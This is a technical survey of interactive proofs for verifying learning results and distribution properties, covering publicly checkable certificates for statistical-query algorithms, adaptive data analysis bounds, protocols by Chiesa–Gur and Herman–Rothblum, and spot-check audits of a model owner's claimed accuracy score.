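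Learning these functions from random examples is still hard for an ordinary computer under the LPN assumption. Caro and colleagues prove that learning them from statistical queries, which return only approximate averages, is hard without any such assumption. Their protocol requires uniform inputs, a roughly known total and a small number of heavy coefficients, and they show that substantially relaxing these conditions would make the verifier much less efficient. For arbitrary input distributions, quantum data of this kind does not significantly reduce the number of examples needed for learning, and the verifier still needs about √d examples.

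### Why uniform inputs matter

All these Fourier-based protocols assume that every string of n bits is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. If the examples are loan applications, adding two of them bit by bit produces nonsense, such as an applicant with an impossible birth date. A dishonest prover could then recognize the real applications among the queries, label them correctly and lie about the rest. Even an honest prover couldn't label the rest correctly, because nobody can say whether a nonexistent applicant would have repaid.

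The verifier also cannot check that the inputs are uniform, because doing so for long strings takes far too many samples, as in the medical records example from Bun and colleagues. If the inputs are not uniform, the soundness theorems do not apply, so the verifier might accept a bad predictor.

The protocols need some assumption about the distribution. Feldman showed in 2009 that without one, membership queries give essentially no advantage in agnostic learning, so an efficient prover with query access would have essentially no advantage over a verifier with only random examples.

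One compromise is testable verification, the setting of the Rademacher lower bound, where soundness must hold for every distribution but completeness only for a known distribution of inputs. This builds on testable learning, in which an algorithm may refuse to answer if it detects that its assumption about the inputs is false. The algorithm only has to detect departures from the assumed distribution that could make its answer wrong. Bun and colleagues gave testable learners for decision trees on uniform bits and for linear classifiers on normally distributed data. These learners output a predictor from the class itself, but they make their own membership queries and do not use a prover.

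According to *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), protocols for agnostic learning have covered only specific classes. Simple query delegation is more flexible because it works with any class the verifier can learn from labeled examples and any distribution from which it can draw unlabeled inputs. A hospital with many unlabeled X-rays could mix in a few hundred that its own radiologists have read and send them all to an outside company for labeling. The company would see only real X-rays, so the known ones would not stand out.

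## Can one published certificate serve every later user of a statistical analysis?

With query delegation, the prover has to label a new set of inputs for every client. If a thousand hospitals wanted to check a company's result, the company would have to interact with each one. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Michael Ngo and Michael Kim propose that the company publish a single proof that each hospital can check alone, using its own data. Their method covers analyses that use data only through statistical queries. It works because answering a series of queries can take far more data than checking the answers.

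### Why reusing data goes wrong

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate k averages, such as the share of patients with a certain property, each to within τ. If the analyst chooses all k queries before seeing the data, on the order of (log k)/τ² records are enough. This number grows slowly with k because the chance that the sample average for any one fixed query is off by more than τ falls exponentially with the sample size.

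This argument fails when later queries depend on earlier answers. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example that first measures how 400 attributes correlate with a label, then makes one more query based on all the results. Suppose there are 1,000 records, and every attribute and label is an independent, fair coin toss. The true rate of agreement between each attribute and the label is then 50%, and all 400 measured rates are very likely to be within seven percentage points of that. The last query measures how often a majority vote of the attributes predicts the label, after reversing each attribute that agreed with the label less than half the time. Because the vote combines 400 small chance correlations in the sample, it is right about 69% of the time on the same 1,000 records, but only half the time on new ones.

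*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the systematic study of this problem. The simplest solution is to use new records for every query, which takes about k/τ² records, ignoring logarithmic factors. A better one is to add random noise to the answers, so that no answer reveals much about particular records. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) used this method to reduce the number of records to about √k/τ². *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reduced it further to about √k/τ + 1/τ². This nearly matches lower bounds from 2014 and 2015, which hold when the set of possible records is very large.

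The randomness is necessary. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any deterministic method to make a large error after about n queries on n records. Randomized methods can answer about n² queries.

### Gradient descent is an adaptive analysis

Each step of gradient descent queries the average gradient of the loss at the current parameters and uses the answer to update them. Since the parameters depend on all the earlier answers, so does the next query. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015), in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that standard gradient methods for convex losses can run on statistical queries alone. The number of queries is roughly the number of parameters times the number of steps, so training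 a model with 1,000 parameters for 1,000 steps takes about a million queries.

*Making Progress Based on False Discoveries* (Livni, 2022) describes a case in which reusing the data makes the gradient badly wrong at the second step. Stochastic gradient descent avoids this by using a new example at every step.

### Verifying an algorithm instead of a class

PAC verification, as Goldwasser and colleagues defined it, compares a predictor with the best one in a class. Many algorithms in use have no proof that they come close to the best. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define PAC verification of an algorithm, in which the verifier's output must have a loss of at most the algorithm's expected loss plus ε. They use the expected loss because the verifier cannot know how well the algorithm did on a sample the verifier never saw.

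One of their examples is a greedy method for finding a vertex cover, a set of vertices that touches every edge. The method goes through the edges in a fixed order, picks each edge that shares no vertex with those already picked, and outputs both ends of every picked edge. Its cover is never more than twice as large as the smallest one. In a graph made of 1,000 separate paths, each with four vertices and three edges, the smallest cover has 2,000 vertices. The greedy method finds it if the middle edges come first in the order, but outputs all 4,000 vertices if the outer edges do. A guarantee of "at most twice the smallest" would allow 4,000 vertices in both cases, but verifying the algorithm allows only slightly more than 2,000 in the first.

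For algorithms that use statistical queries, the benchmark also depends on the errors in the answers. Mutreja and Shafer imagine an algorithm that asks for the average of a quantity that is always 0. A tiny positive answer could encode the ideal output in its digits and still be within the tolerance τ. To rule this out, they compare the verifier's output with the algorithm's performance under nearly the least favorable answers that the tolerance allows.

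Their protocol saves data if the queries in each batch divide the population into few cells. For example, there are 1,024 possible queries about combinations of ten age groups, but the shares of the ten groups determine all the answers. The verifier runs the algorithm, asks the prover for the shares of the cells in each batch, and checks them with an identity tester, as in the protocol for unions of intervals. With at most s cells per batch, this takes on the order of √s/τ² records, up to logarithmic factors, plus some to measure the final loss. Estimating the answers for all possible combinations of cells would take on the order of s/τ² records.

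Unrelated queries violate this constraint quickly. Twenty yes-or-no questions can divide the population into more than a million cells, and 100 questions into about 10^30.

### A certificate made of answers

The constraint is unnecessary if the verifier waits until the analysis is over. By then the queries are fixed, so the verifier can check all k answers with on the order of log k/τ² new records. Mutreja and Shafer and Ngo and Kim made this observation independently, and Ngo and Kim used it to build certificates that anyone can check. For an algorithm that makes no random choices, their method works as follows:

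1. The prover runs the algorithm on its own data, answering each query to within τ/3. It publishes the result h and the list of answers.
2. The user runs the same algorithm on the published answers. This reproduces the queries, so the certificate does not need to include them. The user rejects if the algorithm does not output h.
3. The user estimates all k averages from its own records, each to within τ/3, and rejects if any published answer differs from its estimate by more than 2τ/3.

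If the user accepts, every published answer is within 2τ/3 + τ/3 = τ of the true average. The algorithm could therefore have produced the published run from answers of the required accuracy, so its guarantees for such runs hold for h. When both parties have data from the same distribution, an honest certificate passes because their two estimates of each average differ by at most 2τ/3.

With k = 1,000,000, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14, so the user would need about a seventieth as many records as the prover, ignoring other factors. For τ = 3%, 87,500 records are enough by a standard bound to check all million answers with 95% confidence. Checking a single answer would take about 18,400 records. At one byte per answer, the certificate is one megabyte.

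The saving relative to the prover depends on τ, especially since Gribelyuk and colleagues improved the bound for adaptive queries. The table omits constants and, in the adaptive bounds, logarithmic factors.

| Task, for a million queries | Records needed | With τ = 10% | With τ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the published answers | log k/τ² | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Answer adaptively, 2015 bound | √k/τ² | 100,000 | 10 million |
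| Answer adaptively, 2026 bound | √k/τ + 1/τ² | 10,100 | 110,000 |
| Answer adaptively, new records each time | k/τ² | 100 million | 10 billion |

Under the 2026 bound, checking takes clearly less data than answering only when √k is well above (log k)/τ. At τ = 1%, a million queries are not enough, although the logarithmic factors omitted from the table may still favor the user.

### What acceptance means

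The argument for accepting h does not depend on the prover's data. Ngo and Kim call this property universal soundness: for every user distribution and every prover, the user is very unlikely to accept a result that is not valid on the user's own distribution. This protection also applies when the prover is an honest company whose data came from a different distribution, since its result may be wrong for the user.

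"Valid" means that h meets the goal that the algorithm provably reaches on the user's distribution whenever all the answers it receives are accurate to within τ. If the goal is to be within ε of the best predictor in a class, the user learns that h is that good. But if the goal is only that h came from a correct run of the analysis, the user learns nothing about how well h predicts.

The two distributions do not have to be the same. Suppose a company analyzes data on city patients and asks only about age and blood pressure. A rural clinic whose patients differ in diet and occupation can still accept the certificate if the averages the company asked about are close enough in the two populations.

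However, the clinic may also reject an honest certificate. Suppose τ is 3%, and one of the queries asks for the share of patients over 60, which is 30% in the city and 36% at the clinic. The published answer is at most 31% and the clinic's estimate is at least 35%, so the clinic rejects the certificate, even if h would work well for its patients. One such mismatch among a million queries is enough to cause rejection. Ngo and Kim guarantee acceptance only when the two distributions are identical, and leave guarantees for similar distributions to future work. A prover can make the certificate tolerate small differences by collecting more data. If its answers are accurate to within τ/6, the certificate still passes when every average differs by up to τ/6 between the two populations.

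### Algorithms that make random choices

Many algorithms start from random parameters or make random choices as they run. A dishonest prover could run such an algorithm repeatedly and publish a run in which the random values happened to produce a bad result. In a live protocol, the user prevents this by supplying the random values. For a published certificate, the prover instead derives them by applying a hash function to the earlier part of the run, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

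The prover can still try different runs until the hash function gives it coins it likes, so soundness now holds only against provers with limited computing power. The proof also treats the hash function as perfectly random. Ngo and Kim divide the algorithm into ℓ epochs, each of which begins with new coins and then proceeds without randomness. If the live protocol has soundness error γ, and the prover can evaluate the hash function t times, the certificate's error from this source is at most

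γ × (t + ℓ)!/(t! ℓ!).

With t = 10^12, keeping this bound below one in a million requires γ to be below about 10^(−18) for one epoch and about 6 × 10^(−42) for three. The method therefore suits an algorithm that chooses a random starting point and then runs deterministically, but not one that draws new random bits at each of thousands of steps. The algorithm must also remain correct when whoever answers its queries can see its random bits.

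An interactive protocol avoids both restrictions. The user runs the algorithm with secret random bits, sends the prover one query at a time, and checks all the answers together at the end. The user still needs only about log k/τ² records, but the prover has to take part every time.

### Keeping the user's records private

A user who does not trust the prover may also want to hide their records from it. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* that a verifier can leak information through its messages to the prover and its decision to accept or reject. With a published certificate, the verifier sends no messages, so only the decision can leak information.

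Differential privacy limits this leak. At privacy level η, replacing one person's record can change the probability of either decision by a factor of at most e^η. Ngo and Kim achieve this by changing the last step of the check. The user computes the gap between each published answer and their own estimate from m records, then picks one gap at random, with probability proportional to e^(ηm × gap/2), and rejects if that gap exceeds τ/2. The largest gaps are much more likely to be picked, but replacing one record changes each gap by at most 1/m, so the replacement has little effect on the decision.

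The private check needs on the order of log k/τ² + log k/(τη) records. With τ = 1% and η = 1, the second term adds only about 1% to the first, ignoring constants. Publishing private answers to all k queries would take many more records, and the number would grow at least as fast as √k even for queries fixed in advance. The check needs fewer records because it reveals only one decision.

Privacy also protects a user who checks several certificates on the same records. If a prover sees the decision on one certificate before writing the next, its next queries can depend on the user's sample, and the problem of adaptive analysis returns. The noise limits how much the prover can learn from each decision.

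### Where the savings end

The certificate reduces the amount of data the user needs, but it does not save computing time. The user must repeat every step of the algorithm, then evaluate every query on its own records. For a million queries and 87,500 records, that is 87.5 billion evaluations. Mutreja and Shafer note that a verifier can generally delegate such computation to the prover using standard proof systems.

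For some tasks, the user could learn from scratch with no more data than the check requires. For convex losses with bounded gradients and parameters, stochastic gradient descent gets within ε of the lowest loss with on the order of 1/ε² examples. As Livni emphasizes, it does so without computing an accurate gradient. A certificate for ordinary gradient descent requires accurate answers to all the gradient queries, and checking k answers to within about ε takes on the order of (log k)/ε² examples. Livni also proved that answering 1/ε² gradient queries accurately for every possible analyst takes at least on the order of 1/ε³ examples, so the honest prover may need more data than learning does. In such cases, the certificate is useful mainly to someone who wants to confirm a particular analysis, not just obtain a good model.

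Certificates are also a poor way to prove that a predictor is nearly the best in a rich class. Checking k statistical queries with tolerance τ takes about (log k)/τ² examples, but every PAC verifier needs on the order of √d/ε² examples for a class of VC dimension d. If τ is about as large as ε, log k must therefore be at least on the order of √d. Ngo and Kim conclude that the verifier must make at least 2^(Ω(√d)) queries, where Ω hides a constant factor. This holds even if the verifier and prover interact, as long as the prover sees the queries.

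More accurate queries can reduce this number, but they require more data. The protocol for unions of intervals avoids the problem because its identity tester measures how often different examples fall into the same cell. A statistical query cannot count these matches because it averages a quantity computed from one example at a time.

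## How can a claim about an unknown distribution be checked from a few samples?

Counting how often samples match can help check many claims about data, including claims unrelated to prediction. Suppose a music service has a catalog of N = 1,000,000 songs, and each play is an independent draw from an unknown distribution D over the catalog. The service might tell an association of songwriters that listeners play half of the catalog, or that they play every song equally often. The association can survey a few thousand random plays but doesn't trust the service's records.

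### Properties and distances

A distribution property is a set of distributions, and the claim is that D belongs to it. Three common examples are:

- Uniformity: every song has probability 1/N.
- Support size M: exactly M songs have a probability above zero.
- Entropy k: the average of log₂(1/D(x)) over random plays x is k bits. If all million songs are equally popular, the entropy is 19.9 bits, and halving the number of equally popular songs lowers it by one bit.

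These properties are label-invariant, which means that swapping the songs' names does not affect them. "Older songs get fewer plays" is not label-invariant.

No small sample can rule out a tiny deviation from a claim, so the verifier only has to reject claims that are far from true. The usual measure is the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q,

½ × the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all x.

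The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For example, let D be the distribution of plays across a catalog of one million songs. If listeners play 500,000 of the songs equally often and ignore the rest, D is at distance 1/2 from uniform, because a random play is certain to be one of those 500,000, while a random song from the catalog is one of them only half the time.

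Without a prover, the number of samples needed depends on the claim. For a fixed accuracy and ignoring constants, distinguishing the uniform distribution from distributions far from it takes √N samples, or 1,000 plays. Testing whether D is uniform over some unknown set of songs takes N^(2/3), or 10,000. Estimating the entropy, the support size or the distance from uniform takes N/log N, or about 72,000.

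### Proofs about distributions

Chiesa and Gur (2017) introduced proofs for such claims in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*. In their simplest protocol, the prover sends a full description of D. The verifier checks by computation that the described distribution has the property, then runs an identity tester on its own samples. This works for every property and takes about √N samples, but the description has about N log N bits.

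A long proof can reduce the number of samples much further for some claims. To prove that listeners play at most M songs, the prover can list them. If D is more than 5% away from every distribution over at most M songs, then more than 5% of plays are of songs missing from the list, and 59 random plays will include at least one such song with 95% probability.

Chiesa and Gur also proved that if the proof is a single message, its length times the number of samples the verifier takes must be at least about the number of samples needed without a prover. The same limit applies to any interactive proof where the verifier's coin flips are public, with total communication in place of proof length. For the claim that D is uniform, no single-message proof of any length lets the verifier use fewer than about √N samples.

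Secret coins can avoid the first limit when the service wants to prove the opposite claim, that D is far from uniform. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose between a random play and a random song from the catalog, then shows the prover the song and asks which source it came from. If listeners play only half the catalog, the honest prover answers "catalog" for every unplayed song and "play" for the rest, and is right 75% of the time. If D is uniform, every prover is right only half the time. A hundred rounds are enough to tell these cases apart, regardless of N. This is the protocol for graph non-isomorphism with distributions in place of graphs.

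Proving that D is close to uniform is much harder. If listeners play only a random half of the catalog, a lying prover can behave as if they played all of it. As in the shop example, the verifier cannot distinguish the two cases until its samples contain a repeat, so every interactive proof of this claim needs on the order of √N samples.

### Labeling the verifier's samples

Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, gave a protocol for all label-invariant properties that needs only about √N samples and √N bits of communication. The prover describes only the songs in the verifier's sample instead of the whole catalog:

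1. The verifier sends the prover a sample of plays.
2. The prover tags each song in the sample with its probability, rounded to one of a limited number of levels.
3. The verifier draws a second sample and keeps it secret. For each tag, it counts the matches between the second sample and the songs in the first sample with that tag.
4. The verifier rejects if the number of matches for any common tag differs too much from what the tag implies.
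5. The prover must also pass a test of the entropy that its tags imply.

If the tags are right, they show how many songs there are at each level of popularity. For example, if every sampled song has a probability of 2 in a million, there must be 500,000 such songs. These counts, called a histogram, determine whether D has a given label-invariant property, and the verifier obtains them without learning which songs are popular.

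Suppose both samples contain 5,000 plays, which gives 25 million pairs. If listeners play all one million songs in the catalog equally often, about 25 of these pairs match. If they play only 500,000 of the songs, equally often, about 50 match. A prover that falsely claims the whole catalog is in use must tag every song with a probability of 1 in a million, and the verifier then finds about twice as many matches as expected. The standard deviation of the number of matches is 5 to 7, so the difference is usually clear. The prover can't prevent these matches, because it has to choose its tags without seeing the second sample.

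Songs with a probability above about 1/√N can distort the counts, so they need separate treatment. They appear often enough for the verifier to estimate their probabilities from its own samples.

### A lie that passes the matching test

A prover can still fool the matching test by giving the same tag to some songs that are more popular than it claims and others that are less popular. Suppose 500,000 songs each have a probability of 1 in a million, 166,667 songs each have a probability of 3 in a million, and listeners ignore the rest. Each group gets half of all plays. The prover claims that listeners play only 500,000 songs, each with a probability of 2 in a million.

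A randomly played song has probability 1 or 3 in a million, each half the time, so the average is the claimed 2 in a million. The verifier therefore finds about 50 matches, the number expected if the claim were true. Yet D is at distance at least 1/3 from every distribution uniform over 500,000 songs.

Herman and Rothblum's solution works because such a lie always understates the entropy. If two random plays match with probability c, the entropy is at least log₂(1/c), and it equals this value only when all songs in use are equally popular. Here the claimed entropy is 18.9 bits and the true entropy is 19.1. Herman and Rothblum show that lies spread over many tags also create such a gap if the lies are large enough to matter and pass the matching test.

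The prover therefore must prove that the entropy is as low as its tags imply. The verifier tosses a secret coin. On heads, it hashes a batch of plays into a shorter string. On tails, it picks a random string of the same length. The prover must say which kind of string it received. If the entropy is as low as claimed, likely batches produce only a small share of all possible strings, so an honest prover can usually tell which kind it received. If the entropy is higher, the hashed batches look almost perfectly random, and the prover can only guess.

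The exchange takes two messages, because the verifier can send entropy challenges for all possible claims along with its first sample. But the only known way for the honest prover to answer is to search through the possible batches. This takes more than polynomial time, because the exponent of N grows at least as fast as log N. For the music catalog, even N^(log N) is about 10^83.

### A prover that can do its part

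*Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) replaced the entropy test with one that an honest prover can pass in about N steps. The verifier mixes its first sample with songs picked uniformly from the catalog, and the prover has to tag them all without knowing which songs came from which source. The right tag for songs that listeners never play is "unused". The verifier still counts matches with a second sample, and also checks how many of the uniformly picked songs have each tag.

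In the example, the verifier mixes 5,000 plays with 5,000 songs picked from the catalog. The prover's claim implies that about 2,500 of the catalog picks are in use, but the true number is about 3,333. To hide the difference, the prover has to falsely tag about 800 songs as unused. Its safest choices are songs with a probability of 1 in a million, but each of these is as likely to be a real play as a catalog pick. The verifier rejects if the prover tags any real play as unused. With even 20 false tags, the chance that all 20 songs are catalog picks is only about one in a million.

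To handle general lies, the argument uses an inequality. Consider random plays of songs to which the prover gave a certain tag, and let p be the true probability of the song played. The matching test forces the average of p to equal the tagged value, and the catalog test forces the average of 1/p to equal 1 divided by the tagged value. The average of 1/p is at least 1 divided by the average of p, and the two are equal only if p never varies. So if both tests come out exactly right, every song has the right tag. Most of the proof deals with tests that come out only approximately right.

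The protocol still takes two messages. The verifier uses about √N samples and √N time, and the communication is also about √N. The honest prover needs about N samples and N steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is no more than it takes to estimate the entropy or support size without proving it. These running times assume that the property is easy to decide from the histogram, which holds for the common examples.

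However, the verifier needs many more samples as the required accuracy increases. If σ is the allowed error in the tagged probabilities, the number of samples grows as √N/σ^8.5, while the known lower bound is √N/σ². Learning the entire distribution takes about N/σ² samples. With σ = 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the protocol therefore uses fewer samples than learning the distribution only when N is above 10^13.

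Both protocols also rely on the verifier keeping secrets from the prover. Herman (2024), in *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties*, studied what is possible without such secrets. According to Du and colleagues, the best known bound with public coins is about N^(2/3) samples and bits of communication, compared with √N when the coins are secret. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, try to get below √N by giving the verifier more powerful access to D, such as letting it draw samples from only a set it chooses.

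### When names matter

Many useful claims depend on which values are common. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) covers any property that a circuit of limited depth can decide from a full description of D. A circuit's depth is the number of steps it must perform in sequence.

In the first example, both parties know that the distribution D is uniform over some set of 500,000 songs, and the claim is about which songs are in the set. A string of a million bits can describe D, with a 1 for each song in the set. The parties run an interactive proof of proximity on this string, which reduces the original claim to claims about small blocks of bits. To check these, the verifier has to know the bits in some of the blocks, but from its samples the verifier learns only that certain songs are in the set.

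The verifier therefore asks the prover for the bits. It picks some blocks at random and others because they contain a song from its own sample, without revealing which are which. If the prover changes many 1s to 0s, it will probably change the bit for a song in the verifier's sample, and if it changes many 0s to 1s, it will report too many songs in use. This special case takes only about N^(1/3) samples, or 100 plays, and N^(2/3) bits of communication.

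In general, the songs have different probabilities, and a more popular song gets more 1s in the string. The verifier doesn't know how many 1s each of its sampled songs should have, so it guesses, then uses the 2023 protocol to find out which guesses were right. This requires very accurate probabilities, which takes many samples. The bound is N^(18/19) samples, or about 480,000 plays. Reducing the exponent in the 2023 protocol from 8.5 to the lower bound of 2 would reduce this to N^(5/6), or 100,000 plays.

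The table compares the general protocols. It ignores constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy.

| Protocol | Properties covered | Messages | Verifier's samples (N = 1,000,000) | Communication | Honest prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiesa and Gur | All | 1 | √N (1,000) | N | Polynomial time |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2022 | Label-invariant | 2 | √N (1,000) | √N | More than polynomial time |
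| Herman and Rothblum, 2023 | Label-invariant | 2 | √N (1,000) | √N | N samples and steps |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2024 | Decidable by circuits of limited depth | Grows with the depth | N^(18/19) (480,000) | N^(37/38), plus the depth | N samples, polynomial time |

### Why the prover needs so much data

Testing whether D is uniform over some unknown set of songs takes only about 10,000 plays, yet the honest prover in the 2023 protocol uses about a million. Herman and Rothblum (2025) showed in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* that in any proof system for this property, the honest prover needs on the order of N samples unless the verifier uses on the order of N^(2/3), as many as it would need alone.

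The proof shows that a tester could otherwise imitate the prover without any data. Suppose there were a protocol for catalogs of two million songs in which the honest prover used fewer than 500,000 plays. Someone who wants to test whether listeners play exactly half of a one-million-song catalog, all equally often, could use it as follows:

1. Invent another million songs, and let half of them be equally popular. Combine the two catalogs, with each play equally likely to come from either, and give all two million songs random new names.
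2. Make up the honest prover's sample using only the invented songs, with as many repeats as a real sample from the combined catalog would have.
3. Draw the verifier's sample from the combined catalog, using real plays for the real half.
4. Run the verifier on both samples, and adopt its verdict.

If the claim is true, all the songs in use are equally popular. Because the names are random, nobody can tell that the prover's sample contains only invented songs, so the verifier accepts as it would with an honest prover. If the claim is far from true, the verifier rejects, because a made-up sample is just another way for a prover to cheat. The whole procedure therefore works as a tester, and only the verifier's sample requires real plays, so the verifier must need as many as a tester does.

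The made-up sample can replace the honest prover in any protocol, with any number of messages. A prover could send all its data at the start and let the verifier simulate the rest of the conversation, which changes the communication but not the number of samples. The result also holds for argument systems.

Herman and Rothblum prove similar results for other properties. For the probability that k random samples are all the same, either the verifier needs about N^(1−1/k) samples, as a tester does, or the prover needs about N. For the support size and the distance from uniform, if the verifier uses at most N^(1−c) samples, for some constant c > 0, the prover needs about N. A smaller saving remains possible, such as N/log N samples for the prover and N/(log N)² for the verifier.

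The result does not cover every property. Goldreich and Rothblum (2025), in *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions*, found properties for which the verifier needs fewer samples than a tester and the prover fewer than a learner, though Goldreich describes these properties as unnatural. Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, give a protocol for a more natural claim, that two distributions are far apart rather than identical. The verifier needs about t samples and the prover N/√t, where t is adjustable. With a million songs and t = 100, the verifier needs 100 plays and the prover 100,000, while testing without a prover takes 10,000. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, respond to the negative result by measuring the work of collecting inputs separately from the work of running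 a model on them.

### A lower bound on loss is a distribution property

The hardest part of PAC verification is to prove that no predictor in a class H has a small loss. The distributions D of labeled examples for which L(H), the smallest loss of any predictor in H, is at least ℓ form a distribution property. Total variation distance suits this property because a predictor's loss is the probability that it gets an example wrong, and the probability of any event differs by at most σ between two distributions within distance σ. So if some predictor in H has a loss below ℓ − σ under D, then D is more than σ away from the property, and a sound verifier rejects with high probability.

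This property is usually not label-invariant. If a bank's applicants with scores below 0.5 all default and the rest all repay, the best threshold has a loss of zero. Shuffling the scores among the applicants leaves the histogram unchanged but makes every threshold a poor predictor. The √N protocols of 2022 and 2023 therefore don't apply, but the 2024 protocol does.

Herman and Rothblum describe a client who asks an analyst to find the predictor in H with the fewest errors on a dataset of N records. The client can estimate the loss of the analyst's predictor directly from random records. The analyst then uses the protocol to prove that no predictor in H does much better on the dataset, provided an algorithm of limited depth or memory can find the best one. If the dataset has about as many records as the VC dimension d, the client sees fewer than d records. The saving is small at realistic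 sizes, since the bound for d = 1,000,000 is still about 480,000 records, ignoring other factors.

This proof is about the dataset, whereas PAC verification is about the population on which the client will use the predictor. If the analyst assembled the dataset from unrepresentative customers, the best predictor on that dataset may work poorly for the client. If the client collected a large enough representative dataset itself, it already has enough data to learn from, so the proof saves it work but doesn't reduce the amount of data it must collect.

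Another problem with applying the protocols directly to the population is that the resources they need depend on N, the number of possible examples, while the resources needed for learning depend on d. A loan form with 100 yes-or-no questions and a yes-or-no label has 2^101 possible examples, and even √N is more than a quadrillion. The protocol for unions of intervals merges the inputs into a number of cells proportional to d before using Chiesa and Gur's idea of sending a description and testing it. The merging step depends on the structure of the class, and a generic protocol does not include it.

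For some classes, no such step can help, as Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound shows. For the shop with 200 million products, that bound, N^(18/19), is about 73 million samples, far more than learning takes.

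## How can an auditor confirm a model's measured score with few evaluations?

A buyer or regulator may only need to know whether the score a model's owner reports is true, not whether the model is nearly the best in its class. The owner might claim that a chatbot answers 90% of customers' questions correctly, or that 1% of its outputs are harmful. Such a score is an average over a distribution of inputs, so anyone can estimate it by testing the model on random inputs from that distribution. But the evaluations can be expensive if an expert has to grade every output. In the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, the model's owner acts as the prover and does most of the evaluations, while an auditor acts as the verifier and repeats only a few.

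### Spot checks

No small sample can distinguish a score of 90% from one of 89.99%, so the auditor sets two limits. If the claimed score is 90%, for example, the auditor should be likely to accept it when the true score is within one percentage point, and likely to reject it when the true score is more than three points away. In between, it may do either. The gap between the limits, g, is two points, or 0.02.

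Ignoring constants, an auditor working alone would need 1/g² = 2,500 evaluations. With the owner's help, it can proceed as follows:

1. The auditor draws about 1/g² random inputs, here 2,500, and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports whether each output is correct.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of these reports is too far from 90%.
4. Otherwise, the auditor picks about 1/g of the inputs at random, here 50, and evaluates them itself. It rejects if any result differs from the owner's report.

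If the owner's reports raise the average on these inputs by two points, the owner must have misreported at least 50 of the 2,500 results. Each spot check then has at least a 2% chance of finding a false one, so the auditor has at least a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of catching the owner with 50 checks, and at least a 95% chance with 150. The owner must report every result before learning which ones the auditor will check. If grading an output takes ten minutes, 150 checks take 25 hours, compared with 417 hours for all 2,500 outputs.

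The full guarantee requires more inputs and more checks, because the sample may be unrepresentative and a dishonest owner can exploit the tolerance in step 3. With the margins in Couteau and colleagues' proof, about 74,000 inputs are enough to bring the sample average within half a point of the true score with 95% probability. An owner whose claim is off by more than three points must then misreport at least 0.5% of the results, and about 600 checks will catch this with 95% probability. The auditor still does less than 1% of the evaluations.

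Many other measures can be computed from a few averages. Comparing a model's approval rates for two groups takes four: each group's share of the population, and the share of the population that belongs to each group and gets approved. Small groups require many more samples. If a group makes up 5% of the population, estimating its approval rate to within two points requires estimating the share of the population that is in the group and approved to within about 0.1 points, which makes 1/g² a million. Sampling the group directly takes fewer samples, since the auditor could find 2,500 of its members among about 50,000 random people.

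### How much work is unavoidable?

*Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) began the study of proofs in which neither party reads much of the input. The verifier must read much less than it would need to alone, and the honest prover must not read much more than the verifier would need to alone. One of the paper's protocols verifies the share of ones in a long string of bits, which is like a model's score on a fixed list of inputs. The verifier reads about 1/g bits and the honest prover reads about 1/g³, or 125,000 for g = 0.02, ignoring constants and a factor that depends on the length of the string.

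Amir and colleagues asked whether 1/g² evaluations could be enough for the prover, and the spot-check protocol shows that they are. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol that also needs about that many evaluations but less communication. The owner sends only the total number of correct outputs, then defends it by answering questions about the totals for smaller and smaller groups of inputs. The reduced communication matters little when g = 0.02, because a list of 2,500 yes-or-no results fits in 313 bytes.

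Couteau and colleagues prove that neither party's number of evaluations can be reduced by more than a constant factor, at least for scores not close to 0% or 100%. The auditor needs on the order of 1/g evaluations because a dishonest owner can behave exactly as an honest owner with a slightly better model would. If the two models' results differ on only about a fraction g of the inputs, an auditor who makes far fewer than 1/g evaluations will probably see no difference.

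Together, the owner and auditor need on the order of 1/g² evaluations. If fewer were enough, the auditor could play both roles and estimate the score with fewer evaluations than is statistically possible. The protocol therefore shifts work to the owner without reducing the total.

An honest owner can also draw an unrepresentative sample by chance. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for scores away from the extremes, any protocol that never rejects a true claim requires the two parties to evaluate a fixed fraction of all possible inputs.

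### Why the auditor still has to collect inputs

Spot checks reduce the number of evaluations but not the number of inputs the auditor has to draw. Suppose everyone knows that a chatbot answers all easy questions correctly and all hard ones incorrectly. The auditor then needs no evaluations, and claiming 90% accuracy means claiming that 90% of customers' questions are easy. A dishonest owner can make up questions with any mix of easy and hard ones, so the auditor can rely only on its own sample. Estimating the share of easy questions to within about g takes on the order of 1/g² questions, regardless of how many messages the two parties exchange or how much data the owner has.

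Claims close to 0% or 100% can be an exception. If the owner claims that the model never produces harmful outputs, the auditor can evaluate 149 random outputs and accept if none is harmful. A model with a harmful rate above 2% passes with probability below 5%. This test takes about 1/g inputs and evaluations, and the auditor doesn't need the owner's help.

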